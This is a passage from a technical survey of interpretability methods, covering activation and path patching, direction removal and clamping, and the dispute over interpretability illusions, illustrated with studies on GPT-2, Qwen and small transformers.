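Replacing the state at $m$ changes what every later token receives from $m$. Path patching is more selective. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Researchers can then feed the donor's text into some paths and the recipient's into the rest. For the small model, this gives

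$$\text{score}=0.6\,x_{s\to t}+0.4\,x_{s\to m\to t},$$

and changing only the first copy of $x$ measures the direct route by itself.

To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues leave those paths alone and feed an unrelated text into all the others. They report

$$\text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{\text{average change under the hypothesis}}{\text{average change if no path matters}} .$$

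This can fall below zero, so it is not strictly a share of the signal.

They applied it to a well-known copying mechanism in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". According to the standard account, a first-layer head marks the earlier "athan" as the token that followed "N". A second-layer head, called an induction head, then finds this mark from the final "N" and copies "athan".

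One part of the hypothesis was that the induction head copies only the embedding of "athan" itself, and this explained 64.1% of the effect. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also allowed first-layer heads to process that same token, it explained 86.2%. The rest involves other tokens that the first layer had mixed into this position, so even this simple copying relays a little of their content. The standard account as a whole explained only 28.2%, or 48.6% with the corresponding additions.

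### Corruption, metric and layers

Some patching studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, rather than using a second meaningful text. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the tokens with similar ones. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than with replaced tokens, where it hardly stood out.

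Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". In normal runs, the attention heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct one. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring other heads that guide the copying heads recovered the whole logit difference after a token replacement, but only 0.49 of it after noise. Token replacement also suits frozen probes because both texts can resemble the training data, though it requires prompts whose tokens line up.

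The choice of replaced token also determines which information the patch traces. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both the correct name and its position in the sentence, and patching with this replacement missed most of the three copying heads. Replacing both original names with others in the same positions changes only the correct name, and almost every variant of the method then found all three heads.

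The choice of metric can also hide effects. In the corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so a head that suppresses this answer could lower its probability by at most 0.03. Probability missed one of two such heads, while the logit difference detected both. Heimersheim and Nanda add that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere. Accuracy is cruder still, as with knockouts. Patching $m$ in the small model recovers 40% of the signal but doesn't change the score's sign, so accuracy stays the same.

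Patching several neighbouring layers together can inflate an effect. With windows of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first and interpreting a window's effect as the joint effect of its layers.

### Five tasks over the same text

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used patching to study what happens when a task requires something that the text only implies. Every prompt begins with a table that pairs four languages with letters, followed by three sentences in one of the languages. One of five instructions comes next:

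- Continue the passage.
- Name its language.
- Give the letter that the table assigns to its language.
- Say whether the passage contains a question mark.
- Treat the language as a different one, named in the instruction, and give that language's letter.

The text before the instruction is identical across tasks, so any difference between them must come from what the model has to do. Most experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, a hybrid model with 64 layers in which every fourth layer has ordinary attention.

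A linear probe near the end of the prompt could decode the passage's language in every task. A single set of weights, fitted to four tasks together, scored between 0.575 for the question-mark task and 0.808 for naming the language, compared with 0.090 with shuffled labels. Judging by the probe alone, the language is available at that position whether or not the task needs it.

Mazaheri also used the Jacobian lens, a readout that estimates an activation's average effect on the final layer and uses it to rank every word in the vocabulary. The language's name ranked higher in the letter task than in the question-mark task, although the model answered 94% of both correctly. One explanation is that the language is present at the reading position in every layer and a gate exposes it when needed. The other is that attention brings it there at a certain depth.

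To decide between them, Mazaheri took activations from the end of a prompt containing a passage in another language and patched them into one layer of the recipient run. Mazaheri then measured how much the donor's language rose in the lens three to five layers higher. The effect at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any layer below the mid-depth window, depending on the pairing of donors with recipients, and the lowest confidence limit was 17 times. Replacing only the attention output at layer 39 gave 85% of the effect of replacing the whole state, while replacing only the feed-forward output had an effect in the opposite direction. For one pairing, the layer 39 effect was 30 times the largest effect below the mid-depth window in the letter task, but only 4 times in the question-mark task.

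This is good evidence that attention brings information about the passage's language to the reading position in the middle layers, and brings more of it when the task requires it. It is also evidence against that information being there in usable form from the start. It doesn't show which tokens the information comes from. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage transferred almost nothing, presumably because the rest of the passage still revealed its language. Replacing only the last token of the prompt also didn't change the answer reliably, and Mazaheri had to replace a span of tokens at the end. The information could therefore come directly from the passage or through earlier tokens of the instruction.

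Patches that shifted the lens by similar amounts also had very different effects on the model's answer. At layer 39, patching the whole state, the attention output or a single head shifted the lens by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 respectively on a logarithmic scale, but the effects on the margin of the predicted answer were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35. Patching the whole state produced that answer in 29 of 80 pairs, and patching the attention output produced it in one. A patch that strongly moves a probe's score may likewise have little effect on the model's behaviour.

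### Where to read the effect, and on what scale

Mazaheri varied the patch layer and the readout layer separately, because a readout a few layers above the patch shows whether the content was inserted, while one at a fixed late layer shows whether it survives until then. Content patched in at an early layer has to survive more layers, and attention in those layers can still reach the recipient's own passage.

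Mazaheri inserted values at different layers and read the donor's language at layers 46 to 51. The effect of a value inserted at layer 33 had vanished by then, while about half remained for one inserted at layer 36 and nearly all for those inserted at layer 39 or later. This readout only shows that inserted values begin to last around layer 36. Someone who used it alone could mistake that depth for the one where the model first represents the language, as Mazaheri did before separating the two.

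Mazaheri thinks the loss most likely occurs because the model re-reads the original passage and restores the original language. Masking the passage after an early patch would test this. If the donor's language then survived, the upper layers must have been re-reading the passage. Mazaheri did not run that experiment, and other explanations remain possible, such as a poor fit between the inserted state and its surroundings.

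The scale of the readout matters as much as its depth. Mazaheri's main measure was a percentile rank,

$$R_z=1-\frac{n}{|V|-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of words that rank above the language's name and $|V|=248{,}320$ is the size of the vocabulary. Moving from rank 25 to rank 1 raises $R_z$ by only 0.0001, while moving from rank 10,000 to rank 1,000 raises it by 0.036. In the middle layers the language is already near the top, so this measure has almost no room to register the strongest effects. It put the peak at only 1.1 to 2.7 times the shallow maximum, and no confidence interval excluded a ratio of 1. The window appeared clearly on a logarithmic scale, $L_z=-\log_{10}(1+n)$, where the first move counts for 1.4 and the second for 1.0.

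### Patches that only destroy the answer

The letter task also allows a test of the model's behaviour, because the donor and recipient prompts have different tables. If the patch transfers only the language, the model should look up the donor's language in the recipient's table, which usually gives a letter that is not the correct answer to either prompt.

A patch that merely wrecks the computation can produce the same letter by luck. If the model then picks one of the four letters at random, it hits the predicted one 25% of the time. The unpatched model rarely gives that letter, so a comparison with the unpatched run would report a gain of up to 25 points. This error gave Mazaheri six false positives in one run. The corrected measure subtracts the rate of the other wrong letters:

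$$\Delta = P(\text{predicted letter})-\text{average } P(\text{each other wrong letter}).$$

Under random guessing, this is $0.25-0.25=0$.

| Patched layer | $\Delta$ across three donor pairings | Share of original answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | About 0 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 36 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 39 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 42 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 48–57 | 0.14 to 0.32 | 0.17–0.21 |

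The last column helps separate transfer from damage. The model must choose one of four letters, so the shares add up to one. At layer 39, the figures imply that the two unrelated letters make up at most about 10% of answers, so most of the lost answers changed to the predicted letter. From layer 48 on, the unrelated letters make up at least 30%. Mazaheri treats only layers 36 to 42 as interpretable, because deeper patches replace a nearly finished computation. Real damage is not perfectly random, which can shift $\Delta$ by about 0.015 in either direction.

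In a second model, gemma-4-31B, the interpretable effect appeared at 60% of the network's depth, compared with 56% to 66% in Qwen3.6-27B. To check whether results depend on how donors and recipients are paired, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four random pairings in an object-tracking task. In each pairing, 15 to 23 components had a significant effect, but only 14 had one in all four. Most of the components that were significant in some pairings but not others were single attention heads, so claims about individual heads need more than one pairing.

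### Replacing every position in between

Like blocking one route at a time, patching one possible relay at a time can fail because another relay may supply the original content. Merin therefore replaced the activations at all positions between an equation and the answer at once. In these two-step problems, suppose the recipient is $a=1+b$ with $b=3+2$, and the donor is $a=2+b$ with $b=3+1$, so both have the answer 6. If the intermediate tokens carry the sub-answer $b$, the patch should give the recipient the donor's value of 4, and the model should answer $1+4=5$ instead of 6.

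Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without written reasoning, and Merin used only pairs in which the model solved both problems. Five tokens lie between the equation for $b$ and the position that produces the answer. Merin replaced the whole state at all five tokens after every layer.

| Replaced states | Pairs that differ in the first operand of $b$ | Pairs that differ in the second operand |
|---|---|---|
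| All five intermediate positions | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The differing operand's own token | 90% | 88% |

Each percentage is the share of 1,000 pairs of that type in which the model gave the answer expected if the sub-answer had transferred. The patch is a strong test of carrying because it replaces the intermediate tokens' entire states after every layer, so they can neither keep the original content nor pass on a fresh copy from the equation. Replacing the entire state also means the test does not depend on a probe finding the right direction. The high percentages for the operands show that the model responds to such patches when it uses the replaced content.

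This version could not detect whether a finished answer was carried forward, because donor and recipient have the same answer and transferring it would change nothing. Merin repeated the test with pairs that share the first number of $a$'s equation but have different answers. Replacing the five positions gave the donor's answer in 8.1% and 8.3% of pairs, compared with more than 99% for the operand's token. These rates are below the 10% that Merin had decided in advance to count as carrying, but too high to rule it out, which required an upper confidence limit below 2%.

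Most of the effect came from "=", the last token before the answer position. Patching it alone produced the donor's answer in 5.8% and 5.4% of pairs, while patching the other four positions together did so in 1.1% and 2.0%. Patching does not show whether this token held a finished answer, the sub-answer combined with the other number, or copies of the inputs. Patches to the five positions mattered only from layer 20 of 28 on, so the effect may reflect an early stage of producing the answer rather than a memory of the problem.

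A sweep over layers supports late retrieval from the equation. Replacing an operand's state after layer 22 still produced the predicted answer in 70% or 40% of pairs, depending on the operand. Replacing it after layer 23 did so in only 2% or 1%. From layer 23 on, the answer position held the donor's answer in most pairs whose answers differed. The model therefore mainly re-reads the operands for these single-digit problems. The test does not exclude a weak copy at the end of the equation, which lies outside the five positions. When the pairs differed only in the first operand of $b$, replacing the state at the second operand's token gave the predicted answer in 6% to 7% of pairs.

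### Donors that separate pointers from payloads

Merin's equal-answer pairs work because, if the patch transfers the sub-answer, the model should give an answer that would otherwise be unlikely. The same idea can show whether a token holds a pointer or a payload. In the story experiment described earlier, patching the last token produced "beer" while that token held a pointer and "tea" once it held the payload.

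Prakash and colleagues also traced how the model obtained that pointer. In each story, two characters fill two containers with different drinks. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and the token that names a drink also receives the marks of its character and container. The researchers replaced the states at the drink tokens with those from a story with the same two sentences in reverse order, which swapped the marks but kept the words and the question the same. Patching in layers 33 to 38 made the model name the other drink.

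The model therefore does two lookups. The first uses the character and object in the question to find the right drink's mark, and the second uses this mark to find the drink. The result of the first lookup is a pointer, so a probe at the last token could decode "first drink" well before any information about "coffee" reaches that token.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* extends this design to images. Qwen3-VL-8B receives an image of a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and must give the letter inside a named shape. Donor and recipient differ in both image and question, so each kind of transferred content would produce a different letter. Up to layer 20, patching the activation at the colon just before the answer changed almost nothing. In layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter at the donor's location in the recipient's image, so the patch had transferred a pointer to the location.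 From layer 30 on, it gave the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases.

The pointer forms earlier, at the word for the shape in the question, and 16 attention heads carry it to the colon. To isolate this path, the researchers inserted the donor's pointer at the shape word in one run, then let only those 16 heads read it in a second, otherwise unedited run. The model followed the donor's pointer in 89.0% of cases. When the heads read the original values instead, the patch at the shape word lost its effect in 99.8% of cases. The model relays the pointer through the question and then reads the payload from the image.

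The model can also relay the letter itself through intermediate tokens. Blocking the 32 heads that normally fetch the letter from attending to the image still left 88.2% of answers correct, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also read the letter. Blocking both routes reduced this to 2.6%. Patching revealed the pointer that the model normally follows, but detecting this backup route required blocking both routes together.

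When several panels match, the model lists their letters and has to track its progress. To find out what it tracks, the researchers took the activation at the comma from a donor run that had already listed the letters for panels 2 and 4, and patched it into a recipient run that had written nothing. The recipient's matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6.

| Content of the comma | Predicted next panel |
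|---|---|
| A count: two answers written | 3 |
| A set: panels 2 and 4 done | 1 |
| A place: done up to panel 4 | 6 |

With swaps at layers 13 to 18, the model mostly continued with panel 3, and at layer 20 it continued with panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The comma's activation holds a count in the earlier layers and a place in the image by layer 20. A probe for "progress" could therefore succeed in both ranges while detecting the count in one and the place in the other. The model also recomputes this place from the written answers. When the comma could not attend to the last letter, the model repeated that letter in 67.8% of cases.

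### What attention adds and what the position already holds

Patching an attention block's output separately from the skip connection, the vector to which that output is added, shows which of the two supplies the content. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, did this in 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The models learned to predict groups of three symbols in which a parent variable influences two others, so seeing one symbol gives evidence about the rest.

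They compared all output scores at once. If $\ell$ is the vector of these scores, then

$$R=\frac{\langle \ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{recipient}},\ \ell_{\text{donor}}-\ell_{\text{recipient}}\rangle}{\lVert \ell_{\text{donor}}-\ell_{\text{recipient}}\rVert^2},$$

which measures how far the patch moves the output in the donor's direction. Only one of the two attention layers mattered in each model, and its output recovered much of the difference but not all. The skip connection alone recovered 0.469, and the two together accounted for the whole difference.

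These figures do not measure how much the model retrieves from earlier tokens, because donor and recipient in the final group differed only in the last token. That token can also attend to itself, so part of its own content passes through attention. In a separate analysis, the earlier token contributed essentially nothing to the state at the later position before the working attention layer, and about as much as the later token itself afterwards. Attention therefore delivered the earlier token's content, while the later token's content arrived both through attention and by being carried forward at its own position.

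In a deeper model, the skip connection at layer 30 also contains everything that lower layers have fetched. Splitting the sum at one layer therefore separates what that layer fetches from what was already there, but it doesn't separate content that originated at that position from content that lower layers fetched. The effects of replacing the parts also may not add up to the effect of replacing the whole state. In Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri replaced the outputs of all 14 attention and feed-forward blocks in layers 36 to 42, and $\Delta$ was only 0.025, compared with 0.425 when the whole state at layer 42 was replaced.

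### Head states that repair one prompt but not another

Restoring an activation in its own prompt is easier than moving its content to a new one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested both on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, where Qwen2.5-7B added or subtracted clock times, disabling five heads damaged its answers, and the heads' activations contained readable information about the task. Restoring the leading head's original activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

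Quirke then moved the state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by more, 1.338, with a control donor that had the same operation as the recipient. The patch had therefore moved some general context, not the operation. None of the eight heads or head sets that could repair their own prompt in Quirke's main comparison transferred a computation cleanly.

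A study of carried content needs the same kind of control. If a patch from a story about tea raises a probe's score for "tea", researchers should also patch from a similar story that has the same drink as the recipient. The effect specific to tea is how much more the first patch raises the score than the second.

A portable state may exist even though the transfer failed. When Quirke inserted a known task representation into a prompt that left the task open, success rose from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same representation could not override an explicit instruction. In a small model trained for the purpose, an inserted state did override the instruction in 94% of cases, though only one of three training runs produced such a state. The operation may be spread over more components than Quirke moved. Later layers can also still read the recipient's instruction, which may then override even an inserted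 state that holds the operation.

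## Changing only the direction the probe reads

A whole-state swap replaces everything in a token's vector, so a changed answer does not show that the component the probe reads contributed to the change. In one version of Merin's two-step problems, Qwen2.5-7B writes out the sub-answer $b$ before the final answer. Merin swapped the whole state at the last token of the equation for $b$, its second digit, between two problems, and the model then wrote the other problem's $b$ in 96% of pairs. Swapping only the directions that hold a copy of the digit had the same effect in 96% of pairs. Swapping the directions associated with $b$, after removing whatever they shared with the copy, had that effect in 2% of pairs.

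### Removing or replacing one component

Let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The component of a state $h$ that the probe reads is $(w\cdot h)\,w$, and researchers can subtract it:

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w .$$

The probe then gives the same score for every text. To remove several directions at once, researchers write them as perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and compute $h'=h-UU^{\top}h$. A new probe may still find the content along another direction, so researchers can keep training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe succeeds.

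Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations. They removed properties such as part of speech from the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected the predictions.

The alternative is to replace the component with the one from a donor run:

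$$h'=h_{\text{recipient}}+\big(w\cdot(h_{\text{donor}}-h_{\text{recipient}})\big)\,w .$$

Suppose $w\cdot h$ is 4 when a story mentions tea and 6 when it mentions coffee. Removing the direction sets $w\cdot h$ to 0, a value neither story produces, which can disturb the model for reasons unrelated to drinks. Replacement changes the 4 to 6 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

Either edit necessarily changes a probe's score on the edited vector, so researchers have to measure the effect somewhere else. In the small model, removing the direction for $x$ at the relay $m$, or at the source $s$ after $m$ has made its copy, lowers the score at $t$ by as much as blocking attention from $t$ to the edited token.

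Researchers can also remove the direction at the reading position in layer 20 and apply a probe in layer 40. If the probe detects the signal, a later layer has written it again. Attention may have copied the content from earlier tokens a second time, or a feed-forward block may have rebuilt it from what remained in the vector. Blocking attention to the source between the two layers would help separate these cases, though attention could still copy the content from a relay token.

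### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared direction removal with attention knockout in models small enough to check both. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on balanced strings such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so the model needs that bracket's type.

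Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point. In the example, it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. In the base model, whose vectors have 64 dimensions, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth and 0.35 with true distance. In four harder versions, with more types of bracket or deeper nesting, the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance.

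Sharma and colleagues found that accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners was close to 100%. Removing the depth directions in the harder versions did not lower it. They also removed increasing numbers of distance directions from the base model and compared the damage with that from removing random directions.

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
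|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Random directions presumably overlap with content that the output depends on, while the probe's leading directions mostly don't. Removing 16 or more directions takes out at least a quarter of the vector, so we can learn little about distance in particular from the loss.

Masking attention has a far larger effect. In the second layer, a closing bracket puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. In the harder versions, masking that single connection lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. The model evidently re-reads the type from the opening bracket.

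The model may still use depth and distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys instead, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 directions and by 0.890 with 32. The directions therefore seem to help determine where attention goes. The team did not report a random removal of the same size for this test, so some of the drop may be general damage. Keeping only these directions also harmed the attention pattern, so they are not sufficient for it.

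The location of the removal could explain why the two results differ. Sharma and colleagues trained the probes on the output of the last block. If they removed the directions there too, as their description suggests, the attention that finds the bracket had already run, so the removal could not have affected it.

Their removal of the bracket type itself is harder to interpret. A probe read the type from the residual stream with perfect accuracy, yet removing the probe's directions did much less damage than masking the connection. They conclude that the model uses this information in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But attention adds its results to the residual stream, and the model's output is computed only from that stream. The type must therefore pass through it, and the removal either left a usable copy or was applied before attention brought the type in.

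The contrast also appeared in sentences where a verb must agree with a distant subject. Masking the connection from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed only when the researchers masked the connection in both layers. All these models have two layers with one head each, and each task depends on retrieving one token. A large model has many heads that can fetch the same content, so masking a single connection is unlikely to have as large an effect there.

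### Readable intermediates that the output does not receive

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task with an obvious step-by-step solution. The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and has to give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the answer is 15. One could compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base they had not seen.

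Probes suggested that the models follow these steps. At the token that states $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$, a linear probe explained all the variance in $B^D$ and 96% of the variance in $N/B^D$. A linear regression on the three input numbers explained only 25% and 50%. However, the intermediate values were also quite readable in untrained networks of the same design, so some of the readability comes from the way any such network mixes its inputs.

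To find out what the output uses from this token, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from it, in every layer, with those from a donor prompt. They left the token's own residual stream unchanged. When the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the model always kept its original answer. When the donor differed only in $D$, the model gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. If the output relied on $N/B^D$ from this token, a donor with a different $N$ should have changed some answers.

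This patch gives stronger evidence than removing a probe direction, because it replaces everything the output reads from the token, however the token stores it. It could still miss a quotient that the output also gets from elsewhere. A search for a smaller set of attention routes makes this less likely. The models were still right 93.40% of the time with 28% of the connections between tokens, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output mostly by separate routes.

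The models therefore seem to re-read the inputs and combine them at the output. Darade and Thorat found that the tested route does not transmit the intermediates that a probe finds where that route starts. They do not claim that the step-by-step computation never happens, because they did not work out what the output positions do with the inputs.

### Influence and readability in different layers

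Tokens can also influence the output even when the probe reads little from them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count one to ten simple shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches and predicts the count from a separate summary token.

One experiment used the same object in two images, once alone and once with a second object. Copying the object's middle-layer state from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's prediction from 1 to 2. Since the object was the same, the state must have held information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes recovered the count only weakly from object tokens in those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but swapping the tokens no longer changed the prediction. After the last attention layer, a swap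 can't change it, because the tokens' contents can no longer reach any other token.

The summary token showed a similar mismatch. Probes read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the image tokens into the summary token, so a swapped count would not last. This would be re-reading, but they call the explanation preliminary and did not test it by blocking attention.

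With more objects, the middle-layer swaps often produced predictions below the source image's true count. Copying a rectangle's state from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the prediction from 1 to 2, never to 3. The information that affects the prediction may therefore be a partial count or some other signal that contributes to the count. Removing a count probe's direction from these tokens could easily have left this information in place.

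### Keeping copies out of the swap

Merin's narrower intervention, the copy-controlled clamp, addresses a problem that arises when a value depends on an input the model has copied. Suppose $b=3+d$, and a token's state contains only a copy of the digit $d$, stored as $d\,u$ along some direction $u$. The average state is $2u$ for problems with $b=5$ and $4u$ for problems with $b=7$. The difference lies along $u$, so $u$ looks like a direction for $b$ even though the token doesn't store the sum. Swapping in another problem's component along $u$ changes only the digit. The model then adds 3 to the new digit and writes the other problem's $b$, so the swap appears to have transferred the sum.

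Merin therefore finds one subspace for the candidate value and one for the copied input, each from average activations. The next step removes from the value's subspace whatever it shares with the copy's:

$$U_{\text{clean}}=\operatorname{orth}\big((I-P_{\text{copy}})\,U_{\text{value}}\big).$$

Here $P_{\text{copy}}$ projects onto the copy's subspace, and $\operatorname{orth}$ turns the remaining directions into perpendicular unit vectors. The clamp replaces only the component in $U_{\text{clean}}$ with the donor's. In problems where the model writes $b$, a clamp that still contained the copy changed the written $b$ in 30% of pairs, while the clean clamp changed it in 2%.

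The clean clamp removes so much that it could fail to detect any effect, so Merin tested it one token before the model wrote $b$, when the model was certainly using the value. The clamp made the model write the donor's $b$ in 61% of pairs, while clamping a random subspace never did.

The two-hop recall test is more demanding because the model never writes the value. Merin reused the prompts that ask for the capital of a city's country. Whole-state swaps on these prompts had located the country at the city's last token. To isolate the country information, Merin used the average states for 25 countries, which span 24 dimensions, and removed the directions of the city name's own embeddings.

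| Replaced component | City's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Country directions without the copy | 79% | 0% |
| Copy of the city's name | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |

The figures show how often the answer changed to the other country's capital, over 1,038 pairs with the swap in layers 8, 12 and 16. At the city's token, swapping only the country directions produces most of the effect of swapping the whole state. The probe can also read the country at the prompt's last token, but the model does not use it there.

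The projection barely weakened this test, because it kept 99% of the country's subspace. It can weaken a test much more when the value and the copy share many directions. In five small transformers that were known to use an intermediate value, the projection kept only 26% to 44% of the value's directions, and the clamp detected the value in three of them. In another, the clamp indicated that the value was unused, although clamping without the projection changed the answer in 97% of pairs. A negative result therefore needs a positive control in which the projection keeps a similar share of the value's directions.

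### Swaps that create an effect

Swapping a component can also have an effect where swapping the whole state at the same place has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and show how it arises.

Take a state with two coordinates. The first holds $x$, either +1 or −1, but no later layer reads it, so it is causally disconnected. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 in every normal run, so it is dormant. Now swap the component along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from a donor with state $(1,0)$ into a recipient with state $(-1,0)$. The two differ by $(2,0)$, and

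$$h'=(-1,0)+\big(v\cdot(2,0)\big)\,v=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. Swapping the whole state would have given $(1,0)$, which leaves the output as it was. The value along the diagonal differs between the texts because of the first coordinate, but changing it affects the output because of the second, and the model never connects the two coordinates.

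An ordinary probe cannot rule out such a direction. The second coordinate never varies in normal runs, so probes with weights $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ classify equally well. The risk is greater if researchers choose the direction by its effect, as in distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace that produces a desired output when swapped. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

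Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small, in the task where the model completes a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They used the search to find a direction for which name comes first, both inside the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

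| Replaced component | Inside the feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that later layers don't use eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, every replacement has a similar effect except replacing the disconnected part alone. In the residual stream column, "connected" means readable by the three attention heads that mainly copy the name.

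Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything computed so far at a token position passes through it. They also recommend checking more than a direction's effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effect.

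In a study of relays, this error would be a false positive. Changing the activation along a learned direction at an intermediate token could change a late probe's reading even if that token normally contributes nothing to it. Swapping the whole state at the same token is a check that takes little compute.

### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these effects reflect how networks distribute information, and a good method should find them. They also argue that the test based on the connected part can reject a direction that everyone considers faithful.

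Their example is a small network from the original paper. It maps an input $x$ to the hidden state $(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3=x$, so the third coordinate carries the signal. With $x=1$ in the recipient and $x=5$ in the donor, swapping that coordinate gives an output of 5. The connected part of that coordinate's direction is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and swapping along this vector gives only 1.8, which loses 80% of the effect.

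That loss depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but it removes it. The unit vector is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, the states differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the output becomes

$$1+\frac{4}{\sqrt5}\cdot\frac{2\cdot2+1}{\sqrt5}=5 .$$

This does not fix the test, because the supposedly illusory direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, has the same connected part after rescaling and also passes. Comparing with the whole-state swap does not separate the two directions either, because that swap also gives 5. Swapping along the two directions produces $(1,0,5)$ and $(3,2,1)$, and no input produces either state, so checking whether the edited state could occur normally does not separate them. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one.

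The evidence from GPT-2 is less ambiguous, but the two groups interpret it differently. Wu and colleagues point out that intervening on the direction in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Both groups find a direction in the residual stream that works much better.

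They still disagree about what the feed-forward block contains. The block may play no part in the task, or it may hold two signals that cancel each other until a swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, but they concede that they cannot rule it out for any particular block.

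*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of swapping one direction with that of swapping the whole state at the same site. Even the validated residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole-state swap, at 140.7% against 123.6%. The paper also shows that checking the size of an edit does not guard against this, because a swap along one direction never moves the state further than the whole-state swap does. An effect larger than the whole-state effect is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since other parts of the state may counteract the component.

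### Codes that survive removal

If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may still use the content in a form that the removal left intact, such as a nonlinear code. For example, let $x$ and $r$ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the state be $(x,\,r,\,xr)$. A linear probe reads $x$ from the first coordinate. After that coordinate is removed, each of the other two is independent of $x$, so every linear probe fails. But a feed-forward block can still recover $x$ by multiplying them, since $r\cdot xr=x$.

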